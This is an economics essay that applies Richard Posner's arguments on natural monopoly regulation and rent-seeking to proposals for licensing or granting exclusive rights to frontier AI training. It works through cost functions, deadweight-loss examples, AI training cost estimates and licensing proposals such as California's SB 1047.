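# Posner's case against regulating natural monopolies, and whether it counts against licensing frontier AI training

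## Natural monopoly, deadweight loss and licences to train AI

A natural monopoly is a market in which one firm can meet all demand at lower cost than two or more firms could. Local gas supply is a standard example, because a second company would have to lay a second set of pipes down the same streets, and customers would pay for both. From the late nineteenth century, American governments dealt with such markets through public utility regulation, controlling firms' prices, profits, service and entry to the market. Richard Posner, in *Natural Monopoly and Its Regulation* (1969, reprinted 1999), argued that the costs of this control probably exceed its benefits. In the mid-1970s he added that monopolies created by governments waste more than economists usually count, because firms spend resources on winning and keeping them.

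Some people now want governments to decide who may train the most capable AI models. One way to do this is a training licence, a government permission that a developer needs to begin or continue such training. A far stronger measure is statutory exclusivity, a law that lets only one developer or project do the training. Do Posner's arguments count against either measure, and if so, which safety benefits could outweigh the losses? Posner wrote about power companies, pipelines and telephone networks, so applying his arguments to AI takes steps that he did not supply.

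### Natural monopoly as a property of costs

A monopoly is ordinarily a market with one seller, but Posner used "natural monopoly" for a relationship between demand and the technology of supply, whatever the number of firms. If five firms share a market that is a natural monopoly, either mergers and failures will reduce them to one, or they will go on using more resources than are needed to supply it. A market can also have a single seller for reasons unrelated to cost, such as a patent or a law that shuts out rivals.

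Economists state the idea with a cost function, C(Q), the lowest cost at which a firm can make the quantity Q. Costs are subadditive when one firm can make the total more cheaply than two firms that divide it between them:

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

In *Regulation of Natural Monopoly* (2007), Paul Joskow extends the inequality to any number of firms and requires it to hold over the full range of market demand. In the simplest case, a firm pays a fixed cost F once and then a constant cost c for each unit. To meet a total demand of Q, one firm spends F + cQ and two firms spend 2F + cQ between them, so using a single firm saves F at any level of demand.

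Whether an industry with a large fixed cost is a natural monopoly depends on how unit costs behave at high output and how much buyers want. Joskow illustrates this with the cost function C = 1 + q², which has a fixed cost of 1 and makes each further unit more expensive than the last. To produce 1.2 units, one firm spends 2.44 and two equal firms spend 2.72 in total, so one firm is cheaper. To produce 2 units, one firm spends 5 and two firms spend 4. The costs are equal at the square root of 2, about 1.41 units. The same technology therefore gives a natural monopoly when demand is below that point but not when demand is above it.

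The answer also depends on how one defines the market. Joskow gives the example of breakfast cereal, where the maker of one brand may have average costs that fall as output rises, yet face several close substitutes whose makers have falling costs too. Each brand is then a tiny natural monopoly, but none of the makers has much power over price.

Subadditive cost also doesn't determine what price a lone seller will charge. If a rival could enter the market, sell for a while and leave without losing money, a single firm that charged more than its average cost would lose all its customers to that rival, so it could do no better than break even. Economists call this a contestable market. The usual protection for a monopoly price is sunk cost, money that a firm cannot get back when it leaves. Railway track is mostly sunk cost. Spending on training an AI model is also largely sunk, because a developer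 that gives up can rent out its chips but cannot recover what it spent on months of computation.

### Deadweight loss: Posner's widgets

Deadweight loss is the value lost when a high price or a legal bar keeps a product from people who would have paid more than it costs to make. Posner's example is a widget that costs 4 cents each to produce at any quantity. A monopolist can sell 10,000 widgets at 7 cents, 12,000 at 6 cents, 13,000 at 5 cents or 14,000 at 4 cents. Posner worked out the results for 7 cents and 4 cents, and the two middle rows below follow from the same figures.

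| Price | Widgets sold | Seller's profit | Buyers' surplus | Total | Deadweight loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cents | 10,000 | $300 | $0 | $300 | $50 |
| 6 cents | 12,000 | $240 | $100 | $340 | $10 |
| 5 cents | 13,000 | $130 | $220 | $350 | $0 |
| 4 cents | 14,000 | $0 | $350 | $350 | $0 |

The monopolist chooses a price of 7 cents, where revenue is $700, cost is $400 and profit is $300. Under competition the price would fall to 4 cents. The 10,000 people who would have bought at 7 cents would then save 3 cents each, or $300 in total, which is the profit the seller loses. Who gets this $300 may matter a good deal, but it is a transfer between buyers and seller and does not make society poorer.

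Nobody gets the other $50. At 7 cents, 2,000 people who value a widget at 6 cents go without, as do 1,000 who value it at 5 cents. At the competitive price, the first group would have gained $40 in total and the second $10. This $50 is the deadweight loss, the difference between the $350 consumers' surplus at the competitive price and the $300 monopoly profit. Consumers' surplus is the amount by which buyers' valuations exceed what they pay. The deadweight loss excludes rent-seeking cost, the real resources that firms spend on lobbying, hearings and litigation to win or keep a monopoly.

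Posner's widget market is not a natural monopoly. Each widget costs 4 cents whether one firm makes them all or ten firms do, so having a single producer saves nothing. The market becomes a natural monopoly if each firm also needs a widget machine at a fixed cost of $240, a figure that is not in Posner. A firm selling at 4 cents could not then cover the cost of its machine. The lowest price at which it breaks even is 6 cents, where a margin of 2 cents on 12,000 widgets pays for the machine. Economists call this price second-best because it is the lowest single price the firm can charge without a subsidy. It still carries a deadweight loss of $10, so a perfect regulator who forced the price down from 7 cents to 6 would recover $40 of the $50 lost at 7 cents. Two competing firms would need two machines, costing $480, and no single price brings in more than $300 above running costs, so at least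 one of them would lose money.

This changes what one should compare a monopoly with. In an industry with a heavy fixed cost, a firm cannot charge only the cost of one more unit unless taxpayers make up the difference, because it needs some gap between price and running cost to pay for the fixed cost.

### What a frontier training run is

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous collection of numbers. Training is the computation that sets these numbers, adjusting them repeatedly using text, images and graded tasks until the outputs become useful. A frontier training run produces a model at or near the highest capability yet reached.

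Capability is hard to measure, so researchers often use the amount of training computation instead. In one analysis, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, counted a language model as frontier if it was among the five largest by training computation when it was released. A model can meet one definition and not the other, because a developer with better methods can reach the same capability with less computation. The computation needed to qualify also rises quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

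Few organisations can pay to train frontier AI. Epoch AI names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories within Google and Meta as the frontier developers with the most resources. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's cost estimates up to July 2026. The cost of the most expensive run on record has risen from under a million dollars a decade ago to hundreds of millions, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. These estimates cover energy and wear on the hardware during the run, and they are very uncertain.

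They also leave out most of what a developer spends to get that far. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) separates the final run, which produces the released model, from earlier work such as smaller-scale experiments, generating artificial training data, and training models that are never released. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on final runs. The final-run share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. Three companies is a small sample, and each estimate has wide error bars, but in all three the final run was the smaller part. All of this research spending belongs in F, because none of it depends on how many people later use the model. A licence that covers only the final run therefore applies to a small part of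 the fixed cost, although the rest is of little commercial use without a final run.

Once a model is trained, copying its weights costs almost nothing, and answering one more question takes only some time on a chip that can serve many users. The cost of answering is also falling fast. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measured the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year.

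A model that costs little per use can still cost a lot to run in total. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computation for research and training and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. The budget that covers both has since grown much larger. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

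In the notation above, F is very large, c is small, and q is so large that cq runs to billions. A natural monopoly is possible with these costs. To tell whether frontier training is one, we need evidence about demand, substitutes and rivals' costs as well as the size of F.

### Price rules, entry rules and safety rules

People use the word "regulation" for at least three things that governments do to firms, and they often apply arguments against one to another. Robert Litan, in *Regulation*, gives the usual division into economic and social regulation. Economic regulation limits who can enter a business and what prices they may charge. Social regulation governs how any business operates, typically because its operations can harm people who are not party to the sale. Den Hertog (1998) divides economic regulation into rules about the structure of a market, such as restrictions on entry, and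 rules about conduct within it, such as price controls.

In the widget market, a price rule requires the monopolist to sell at 6 cents instead of 7. This leaves the monopoly in place but is meant to limit the damage. An entry rule forbids a second firm to make widgets. If the market could support several firms, that rule can create a monopoly that people will later want to control. A safety rule lets anyone make widgets, as long as every widget has a guard.

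Safety rules also cost money. In Posner's original example, with no fixed cost, a guard that adds a cent to the cost of each widget would raise the competitive price to 5 cents and cost society $130, a cent for each of the 13,000 widgets that people still buy. But that money pays for the guard, and the market stays competitive. Whether the guard is worth $130 depends on the injuries it prevents, which the calculation of deadweight loss doesn't include.

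Public utility regulation combines price rules with entry rules. Posner listed controls over profits, specific rates, quality of service, the extension and abandonment of service, and permission to enter the business. The entry rules bar rivals to preserve the savings from having a single producer, and the price rules are supposed to stop that producer from exploiting its position.

Licences are harder to classify, because they can be used either to limit entry to a market or to prevent harm. Litan treats taxi licences as entry controls, but notes that governments continue to license doctors and nuclear power plants because a bad provider could do substantial or irreparable damage. Den Hertog puts professional qualification rules under economic regulation and lists permits among the tools of social regulation.

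American bank charters changed from a restriction on entry to mainly a safety check. Regulators once examined closely whether a new bank was needed, which in practice protected existing banks. Later they considered only whether the applicant had enough capital and reputable owners. A training licence's function likewise depends on the grounds for refusal. It restricts entry if an agency can refuse a developer that meets every published safety condition on the ground that there are already enough developers, but it is mainly a safety rule if the agency can refuse only developers that fail a condition.

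A demanding licence condition can keep firms out without anyone intending it. A test that costs $50 million is a minor expense for a developer that spends billions, but it may put a small one out of business. The OECD's *Regulatory Reform* (1996) also warned that permits and licences meant to protect the public can delay investment decisions and add to uncertainty, so that firms invest less. Statutory exclusivity, by contrast, deliberately bars every developer but one, however safe the others may be. It would also make monopoly pricing a concern again, because the one permitted developer would have no rival at the frontier to undercut it.

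## What Posner argued and what he left out

People often conflate Posner's 1969 argument about regulating natural monopolies with his 1974 argument about what firms spend to win monopolies of any kind. The two partly conflict, because the later one makes monopoly look a good deal worse.

### The 1969 argument

When Posner wrote *Natural Monopoly and Its Regulation*, most specialists took regulation for granted and argued about how to improve it. He had dealt with regulated industries as a government lawyer and had come to doubt whether governments should regulate them in this way at all. His article identifies the ways an unregulated natural monopolist might harm the public, roughly estimates what regulation achieves and costs, considers reforms, and then turns to alternatives.

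Critics of monopoly prices objected to more than deadweight loss. High prices move wealth from consumers to shareholders, who are probably richer. Richer people save more of their income, so the transfer might deepen a recession, and a monopolist may also be slow to cut prices when demand falls. A firm that earns large profits without effort may stop trying to reduce its costs. Posner doubted that an unregulated monopolist would usually charge far more than other firms would for the same service, and that society should be deeply concerned if it did.

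Posner did not accept every argument that favored his case. Some economists of the time held that managers of large corporations care more about security, staff and pleasant offices than about profit, which might suggest that an unregulated monopolist would keep its prices low. Posner called this dubious, because managers usually own shares, need outside capital and face the threat of a takeover. Even managers who don't care about profit would need high prices to fund high salaries or cover rising costs, just as they would to pay shareholders. The same would be true of an AI developer with a charitable mission that held exclusive rights and charged high prices to fund more research.

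Posner concluded that public utility regulation is "probably not a useful exertion of governmental powers" and that nobody could show that its benefits exceed its costs. This is partly a claim about the burden of proof, and it is weaker than saying that someone has measured the costs and found them larger.

He also limited the conclusion in two ways, and both matter a great deal for AI.

One limit of Posner's case is that he assumed antitrust law, which prohibits cartels, anticompetitive mergers and the abuse of monopoly power, would stay in force. He was therefore comparing a regulated monopolist with an unregulated one that a court could still punish for conspiring with rivals or driving them out unlawfully. A statute that gave one firm exclusive rights would remove much of this protection, because an antitrust case can't bring in a competitor that the statute forbids. So Posner's preference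 for leaving a natural monopolist alone doesn't apply to a monopolist whose position the law guarantees.

Posner also limited his critique by excluding rules that enforce standards of health or safety. He wrote that he intended no general challenge to the regulation of business, but he did not claim that health and safety rules are worth their cost. The 1969 article therefore gives no direct reason to oppose a training licence that an agency can refuse only to developers that fail published safety conditions. Opponents of such a licence need another argument, such as evidence that the conditions cost too much or prevent too little harm. But a government that permits only one developer is controlling entry, even if it cites safety as its reason, and Posner listed control of entry among the controls he was questioning.

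The popular version of his claim leaves out both limits. The Cato Institute's *Posner on monopolies* (1999), written to promote the reprint of the article, summarises it in three statements: people exaggerate the evils of natural monopoly, regulation may do little to control them, and regulation costs a great deal. This is a fair summary of the thesis, but a reader who sees only those three statements could easily take them for an argument against regulating AI developers at all, which is the kind of general challenge Posner disclaimed.

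### The 1974 argument: competing for a monopoly

The older measure of monopoly's social cost counts only the deadweight loss and excludes the monopolist's profit as a mere transfer. In *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, Posner (1974) argued that this overlooks how firms come to have monopolies. He compared the pursuit of monopoly to theft, an analogy the economist Gordon Tullock had used in 1967. A stolen radio is a transfer from the owner to the thief, but the chance of stealing radios leads some people to spend their time stealing and others to buy locks, and society loses whatever those people could have produced instead. The chance of a monopoly profit likewise draws lawyers, lobbyists and managers into trying to get it.

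How much do they use up? Posner made two simplifying assumptions.

The first assumption is that firms compete to obtain a monopoly. They keep spending until the last dollar adds only a dollar to the monopoly's expected value, so on average they make no profit from seeking it. The other assumption is that the cost of these efforts stays constant. If lobbyists charged more as demand for them rose, part of the spending would be another transfer, to the lobbyists. With a constant cost, all the spending uses resources that could have produced something else. Together the assumptions imply that firms waste an amount equal to the whole expected profit, which is a dissipation rate of 1.

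The size of the loss then follows from a little algebra. Let R be the industry's revenue at the competitive price, and let p be the proportion by which monopoly raises that price. Let e be the elasticity of demand, the percentage fall in sales when the price rises by 1%, written as a positive number. If demand follows a straight line, sales fall by the proportion ep. The monopolist collects the extra p on the sales that remain, so its profit, which economists draw as a rectangle and Posner labels L, is

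L = Rp(1 − ep)

The deadweight loss D is a triangle. Its height is the price rise and its base is the lost sales, so

D = ½ × R × p × ep = Rep²/2

Dividing one by the other, and then adding them, gives the two formulas in the working paper:

D/L = ep / (2(1 − ep))

D + L = R(p − ep²/2)

If monopoly raises a price by 10% and the elasticity is 1, the deadweight loss is 0.5% of the industry's competitive revenue and the profit is 9%. On the older view, society loses only the deadweight loss. Posner also counts the profit as a loss, which brings the total to 9.5%, nineteen times as much. This ratio is largest for small price rises, because the deadweight loss depends on the square of the price rise. In the widget market described earlier, Posner's assumptions raise the loss from $50 to $350.

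A monopolist that could charge each buyer exactly what the product was worth to that buyer would turn nobody away, so it would cause no deadweight loss. But under Posner's assumptions it would be more wasteful than a monopolist with a single price, because it would make the largest possible profit and firms would spend the most to win that position.

Posner argued that waste this large can go unnoticed because most of the money is spent on failed attempts. He imagined ten firms competing for a monopoly worth $1 million, each with an equal chance of getting it and each willing to spend $100,000. An investigator who looked only at the winner's accounts would find that it spent $100,000 on a prize worth ten times as much. The nine losers spent the other $900,000 on failed lobbying campaigns and rejected applications. Anyone who estimates the rent-seeking cost of a capped AI licence from the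 successful applicants' lobbying budgets would underestimate it for the same reason.

Bribery does not avoid the problem either. A bribe is only a transfer from the firm to an official, but the prospect of bribes leads people to spend time and money competing for the official's job.

### How large Posner thought the waste was

In 1974 the standard estimate of the deadweight loss from monopoly was Arnold Harberger's. Twenty years earlier, he had concluded that monopoly in American manufacturing caused a loss of at most 0.1% of gross national product (GNP), the value of a country's output in a year. He estimated that monopoly prices were on average about 6% above competitive ones. From those figures, Posner calculated a total loss, including L, of about 3.4% of GNP. He then rejected this result because Harberger had worked out the price rise from firms' profit rates. If firms spend their expected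 monopoly profit on obtaining the monopoly, their accounts will show ordinary profits, so the price rise can't be worked out from profit rates.

Posner used estimates of prices instead. For six industries in which government rules limited competition (physicians' services, eyeglasses, milk, trucking, oil and airlines), he calculated that the total cost of those rules averaged 20.4% of revenue. Industries with such controls produced about 17% of GNP, and he assumed that half of their output came from similarly regulated markets, which gave a loss of 1.7% of GNP. For manufacturing and mining, which produced 30% of GNP, he assumed prices about 2% above the competitive level, which gave a loss of 0.6% of GNP.

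The figure for regulated industries appears to contain a mistake, which is easiest to see in the case of airlines. Posner averaged several estimates of how much the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then controlled American air fares and routes, had raised the price of flying, and got 66%. Of every $1.66 a passenger paid, 66 cents was above the competitive price, so L was about 40% of the airlines' revenue. Posner assumed that the fare was the most profitable one and that demand followed a straight line, in which case, as he states, D is half of L, or 20% of revenue. The total should therefore be 60%, but the working paper gives 20%, which results from subtracting D from L instead of adding it.

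The same problem affects other industries. The table below gives L and L + D for five of the six, next to the totals in the working paper. L and L + D are calculated from Posner's price rises, using the assumptions he made for airlines. Posner gave two totals for each industry because he used two estimates of elasticity.

| Industry | Price rise due to regulation | L, share of revenue | L + D, share of revenue | Totals in the working paper |
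|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 34% | 25% | 38% | 13% and 24% |
| Milk | 11% | 10% | 15% | 5% and 10% |
| Trucking | 62% | 38% | 57% | 19% and 30% |
| Oil | 65% | 39% | 59% | 20% and 32% |
| Airlines | 66% | 40% | 60% | 20% and 19% |

A different elasticity would change D, but no elasticity can bring the total below L, and most of the working paper's totals are below L. For these five industries, L alone averages 31% of revenue and L + D averages 46%. Replacing 20.4% with those averages in the rest of Posner's calculation gives a loss of between 2.6% and 3.9% of GNP, not 1.7%. The working paper was a preliminary draft, so the source for Posner's final figures is the published version, Posner (1975), in the *Journal of Political Economy*.

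Correcting the calculation strengthens his conclusion on paper, but some of the inputs are still guesses. One is the 2% price rise in manufacturing, which Posner chose because he reasoned that secret cartels are rarely effective and that antitrust law deters open ones. If he had used Harberger's 6%, the same method would have given a loss of about 1.8% of GNP for manufacturing and mining, slightly more than his published estimate for the regulated industries. Cowling and Mueller (1978) summarised him as finding that regulation was the real problem and private market power was not. He did tentatively conclude that, but the ranking depends heavily on assumed prices. Cowling and Mueller also cite David Kamerschen, who largely followed Harberger's method, assumed that firms charge full monopoly prices, and estimated a welfare loss as high as 6%.

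### Do firms really spend the whole profit?

Everything in the 1974 argument except the deadweight loss depends on the dissipation rate. Posner defended a rate of 1 mainly by arguing that anyone can try for a monopoly, whether by applying for a patent or a television licence or by lobbying for a favourable law.

That is less convincing when few firms can win. Suppose firms compete for Posner's $1 million prize, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, as if they were buying lottery tickets. With n equal firms, the most profitable amount for each to spend is the prize multiplied by (n − 1)/n². Ten firms would each spend $90,000, or $900,000 in all, which is close to Posner's result. Two firms would each spend $250,000, leaving half the prize as profit. A firm with no serious rival would need to spend almost nothing.

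But the dissipation rate can be high even with few rivals. If the prize always goes to whichever firm spends the most, and the losers cannot recover their money, two equal firms will on average spend the full $1 million between them. So the rate depends on how the government chooses the winner as well as on how many firms compete. Only a handful of developers can afford frontier training, and the rate in a contest for an exclusive right to do it could fall almost anywhere between these cases.

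Posner himself recognised exceptions, including labour unions that restrict their membership. If a union wage is above the market rate, workers should spend heavily to get in, but unions had often admitted people on grounds that money could not buy, such as being white or the son of a member. The rules were ugly, but Posner's point was only that applicants waste little on a contest they cannot influence. It follows that a licence awarded on grounds open to persuasion, such as which developer would best serve the public interest, invites more spending than one awarded on fixed criteria.

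Spending can also produce something useful. The Civil Aeronautics Board kept fares high but did not limit service, so airlines competed by improving service until the extra cost absorbed the profit. Passengers benefited, though by less than the improvements cost, and Posner conceded that not all of the loss he had calculated for airlines was pure waste. A Purdue University study with nearly the same title as his, *Social costs of monopoly and regulation*, applied his assumption to a domestic airline industry and found that it can seriously overestimate the cost, for example when a regulated firm uses its monopoly profit to attract customers from unregulated competitors.

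Patents are the clearest case in which spending to win a monopoly may be worthwhile. The prospect of a temporary monopoly draws money into research, which is useful if the market would otherwise produce too few inventions. Posner accepted this as the economic justification for patents but denied that it applied to airline regulation. Whether it applies to a training licence depends on what applicants have to spend money on. Money spent making a model safer, to meet a condition that really measures safety, is like the cost of the guard on the widget, while money spent persuading officials that a rival's model is unsafe is a rent-seeking cost.

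### Where the two arguments conflict

In 1969 Posner treated the transfer from buyers to a monopolist as a question of fairness, which by itself wasted nothing. By 1974 he was counting an equal amount as waste. If the later view is right, an unregulated natural monopoly wastes more than the 1969 article suggested, because several firms might build networks or factories in the hope of being the one that survives, and together they could spend as much as the monopoly would later earn in profit.

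Posner came close to this point when he discussed mergers. Oliver Williamson had argued that even a small cost saving could outweigh the deadweight loss when two firms merge and raise their prices. Posner replied that the merged firm's extra profit would attract an equal amount of spending, which, together with the deadweight loss, could exceed the saving. He claimed only that nobody should presume a net gain. The same doubt applies to a single national AI project. It would avoid paying several times for much the same research, as its supporters sometimes argue, but that saving has to be weighed against whatever developers spend on becoming the one the government chooses.

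In 1974 Posner argued against regulation that keeps competitors out or prices up. None of the industries in the table is an obvious natural monopoly, and he attributed their high prices to rules restraining firms that would otherwise have competed. His argument doesn't really count against controlling a natural monopolist's prices. A regulator that held those prices close to average cost would shrink the profit, so firms would have less to fight over, although they would still spend money on disputes about the permitted price.

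The two papers are therefore relevant to different AI policies. The 1969 article is relevant to proposals to control the prices or profits of a developer that has become dominant through lower costs. The 1974 paper is relevant to capped licences and statutory exclusivity, where the government decides who gets a valuable privilege. An uncapped licence creates no monopoly to compete for, unless its conditions are so expensive that only a few developers can afford to meet them.

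### What studies of regulated utilities found

William Shepherd, an economist who had worked on utilities since the 1960s, wrote the most thorough reply to the claim that regulation does great damage. In *Regulation and Efficiency* (1992), he reviewed the research and concluded that it had not shown substantial efficiency losses outside transport. State utility commissions, which had an interest in the answer, paid for the review, but it describes the individual studies in enough detail for readers to judge for themselves.

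Shepherd estimated that the direct cost of regulation, meaning the commissions' budgets plus what companies spent dealing with them, was probably less than 0.2% of company revenue in nearly all cases. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that utilities spend most of their monopoly profit on keeping it. Posner could answer that the figure leaves out what firms spent to win their franchises and what the losers spent. Still, if regulating utilities was very costly, most of the cost must have come from making the companies inefficient.

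Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson proposed the best-known theory of how that might happen in 1962. Regulators usually let a utility earn a fixed percentage on the capital it has invested, and if that percentage is higher than the cost of borrowing, the utility can increase its profit by building more than it needs. Shepherd examined five studies that looked for this effect among electricity companies. Leon Courville found it in most of the power stations he studied, and estimated that costs were 12% above the minimum at average output and 6% above it at peak output. Across the country, the excess came to between $220 million and $437 million for 1962. Shepherd thought Courville's data too weak to support his figure. Robert Spann and H. Craig Peterson found signs of overinvestment but did not estimate what it cost, and Thomas Moore and William Boyes did not confirm the effect.

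Moore's results support one half of Posner's case and count against the other. Moore found that in 1962 regulated private companies charged about what an unregulated monopolist would have charged, or at most about 5% less. City-owned systems charged 10% to 20% less than the monopoly price. So regulation did little to hold prices down, as Posner suspected. But Moore found no sign that it had led private companies to use too much capital. Shepherd, citing Posner's 1969 article, also reports that utilities' profit rates were below those of a pure monopolist but much the same as those of unregulated firms of similar size and risk.

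A likely explanation is that regulators did little. Between the 1930s and 1964, the Federal Communications Commission held no formal hearing on the prices of AT&T, which dominated the American telephone system. Costs were falling, and commissions mostly approved the price cuts that companies proposed. Companies kept the savings until the next review, which gave them a reason to keep cutting costs. Regulation this passive could do little good or harm. Posner himself wrote in a separate working paper, *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974), that the evidence of bad management at regulatory agencies was surprisingly weak.

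This kind of evidence gives only limited guidance on training licences. A utility commission that approved a price cut two years late did modest damage, but an agency that took two years to approve a training run would hold up a developer in an industry where the computation used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year.

### What deregulation showed

From the mid-1970s the United States removed most price and entry controls from airlines, trucking and railways. Shepherd collected before-and-after estimates from a review by Robert Hahn and John Hird, who described most such figures as "guess-timates". The yearly efficiency cost of regulating trucking fell from $1–2.5 billion in 1978 to nothing in 1988. The cost for airlines was $2–5 billion in 1978. Deregulation removed much of it at first, but by 1988 travellers and airlines were losing about $3.8 billion a year because a few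 carriers controlled scarce airport gates and runway slots. Shepherd took this as a sign that market dominance had returned and cancelled much of the earlier gain.

These results support Posner's view of entry controls. They are much weaker evidence about natural monopoly, because airlines, railways and trucking companies were not monopolies before deregulation.

Telephone and electricity companies would have made a better test of the 1969 article, but nobody had run that test. According to Shepherd, no regulated utility monopoly in the United States had moved through deregulation to effective competition by 1992. He thought effective competition needs at least five comparable firms, none of them dominant, in a market that others can easily enter. Without those conditions, he expected an unregulated dominant firm to harm efficiency and innovation about as much as a regulated monopoly does.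 This contradicts Posner's suggestion that society might do better to leave the monopolist alone. Neither had a case in which a government had left a monopolist alone and someone had measured the result.

In his preface to the 1999 reprint, which the Cato Institute quotes, Posner wrote that the article now seemed tame. He said regulation had broken down under the inflation of the 1970s and technical change that favoured competition. Long-distance telephone service had stopped being a natural monopoly, and he thought local networks of wires and pipes might soon follow.

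If he was right about the cause, this was not a test of leaving natural monopolies unregulated either, because the natural monopolies had disappeared. It does show that a single firm's cost advantage can be temporary. Shepherd observes that regulators had treated nearly all of the telephone and electricity sectors as natural monopolies when only parts of them were. A legislature that gave one AI developer exclusive rights because training was too expensive to duplicate would need a way to tell when that was no longer true, and the developer would have a strong incentive to argue that it still was.

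## Sorting licensing proposals by how far they restrict entry

People use the word "licensing" for measures as different as a form that a developer files with a state office and a law that reserves frontier training for one company. Posner's objection to entry controls has almost no bearing on the form and applies in full to the exclusive right. Most actual proposals fall between those extremes, and their titles are a poor guide to where. It helps to ask the same five questions of each one:

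1. Which act needs permission: training a model, using it inside the company, or releasing it to customers?
2. Which developers or models does the rule cover?
3. Does the law limit how many developers can have permission?
4. On what grounds can the regulator refuse?
5. Does the regulator also control prices or profits?

Which act needs a licence matters because developers use their own models to write code or run experiments before any customer sees them. A rule that covers only release leaves both training and this internal use unrestricted. Proposals also differ in what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under a licensing law, developers have to wait for approval, so a slow or understaffed agency delays all of them. If officials can only order a halt, developers can carry on until they do. Press summaries often obscure this difference by describing both as letting the government "block"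 a model.

As with American bank charters, the grounds for refusal can matter as much as a formal limit on numbers.

None of the laws and bills discussed below, as published or reported, sets what a developer may charge or earn. Posner's case against controlling a natural monopolist's prices and profits therefore applies little to them so far, which leaves his objection to controls on entry to consider.

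### From registration to an exclusive right

The least restrictive proposals require a developer to register with an agency, publish its safety procedures and pay an auditor to check that it follows them. Registration becomes a licence only if an official can refuse it. A stop-order law goes further by letting officials halt a model they judge dangerous. Under release approval, a developer needs the agency's consent before putting a finished model on the market. An uncapped training licence requires that consent before the training run, and every developer that meets the published conditions gets one. A capped licence excludes some qualified developers, and statutory exclusivity excludes all but one.

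On Posner's reasoning, the entry argument begins to apply when an agency can reject a developer that has met every published condition, though he did not draw this line himself. On paper, the capped licence is the first on the scale that allows such a rejection.

Established developers can have reason to spend money obstructing a rival even when the law caps nothing, because delay alone is valuable to them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model would take $200 million a month in profit from an established developer. Delaying the model's approval by three months would be worth $600 million to that developer, which would have good reason to send the agency lawyers, experts and unfavourable test results. Vague standards make such spending more likely to succeed, so on Posner's reasoning, release approval with an open-ended test may be worse than a training licence with precise conditions.

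### The licensing debate of 2023

Much of this debate's vocabulary comes from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023). Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that a licence might well have covered, although not every author endorsed every claim. They compared voluntary certification, penalties that a supervisory authority imposes after a breach, and licences that a developer must obtain in advance. They also distinguished a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one.

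A deployment licence resembles drug approval, in which a company has to show that it has tested its product properly before selling it. Anderljung and colleagues thought a deployment licence might not be enough. Someone could steal or leak a model before its release. Developers also run models internally and try them on paid testers, so a model can have large effects before its launch, and a company may never intend to release some models. A development licence could therefore require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. It would also give the regulator advance notice of new models.

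They admitted that few industries need permission at the development stage, but they found two precedents. American experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone can test them. People who handle certain dangerous microbes and toxins must register with the government, pass security checks and accept inspections. Both rules govern how people handle a hazard, and neither, as they describe them, limits the number of participants. Their development licence is likewise an uncapped training licence. They wanted conditions that new entrants could bear, and suggested subsidies for smaller organisations.

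They left open whether the government should license the developer or each activity. If every training run needs its own licence, rivals can try to delay each one. A single licence for the whole company, like a bank's, gives them fewer chances to do so, but the outcome matters far more.

Anderljung and colleagues conceded that licensing the models of 2023 might impose burdens out of proportion to the danger, and that early rules might become fixed before anyone understood the technology. They wanted licences only for the highest-risk activities, and only where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They also acknowledged that nobody yet had a robust set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Under Posner's argument, this last admission is the most serious, because without a reliable test an agency can't publish a condition that a developer plainly meets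 or fails. It has to rely on judgement, which applicants and their rivals would spend money trying to influence.

### Covering models or covering companies

Unlike release approval, a training licence requires the agency to decide before the model exists. The agency can't test the model's capabilities, so it has to rely on something it can observe in advance, such as the planned computation or the size of the company.

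California's legislature tried a computation threshold in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill would have required safety plans and reasonable care but not a licence, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argued that the threshold was already failing. Critics had warned that the bill would cover ordinary models as computation became cheaper, so legislators added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Soon after the veto, OpenAI released o1, which does better when it has more computing time to work on each answer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding even though it almost certainly fell below the threshold.

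Even counting the operations is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan asked whether the total should include the computation used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that the developer restarts from an earlier point. It is also unclear when training ends if a model keeps learning after release. A legislature could answer these questions, but two states might answer them differently, and a developer could arrange its work to stay just under the threshold.

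They proposed covering companies instead, for example those whose yearly spending on AI research passes some amount. They took no position on how strict the duties should be, so their trigger could be used with either a published safety plan or a full licence. On Posner's reasoning, this trigger has an advantage because a small newcomer has no duties until it has grown. The drawback is that a small team with a cheap and powerful new method could train a dangerous model without anyone's permission.

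Newcomers that start well below a fixed computation threshold can soon reach it. If a developer's largest training run used a tenth of the threshold, and its runs grew at the industry's recent rate of about fivefold a year, it would reach the threshold in about 17 months.

### State laws in force or about to take effect

California, New York and Illinois all have frontier AI laws, and none of them requires permission to train a model. The American Enterprise Institute report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

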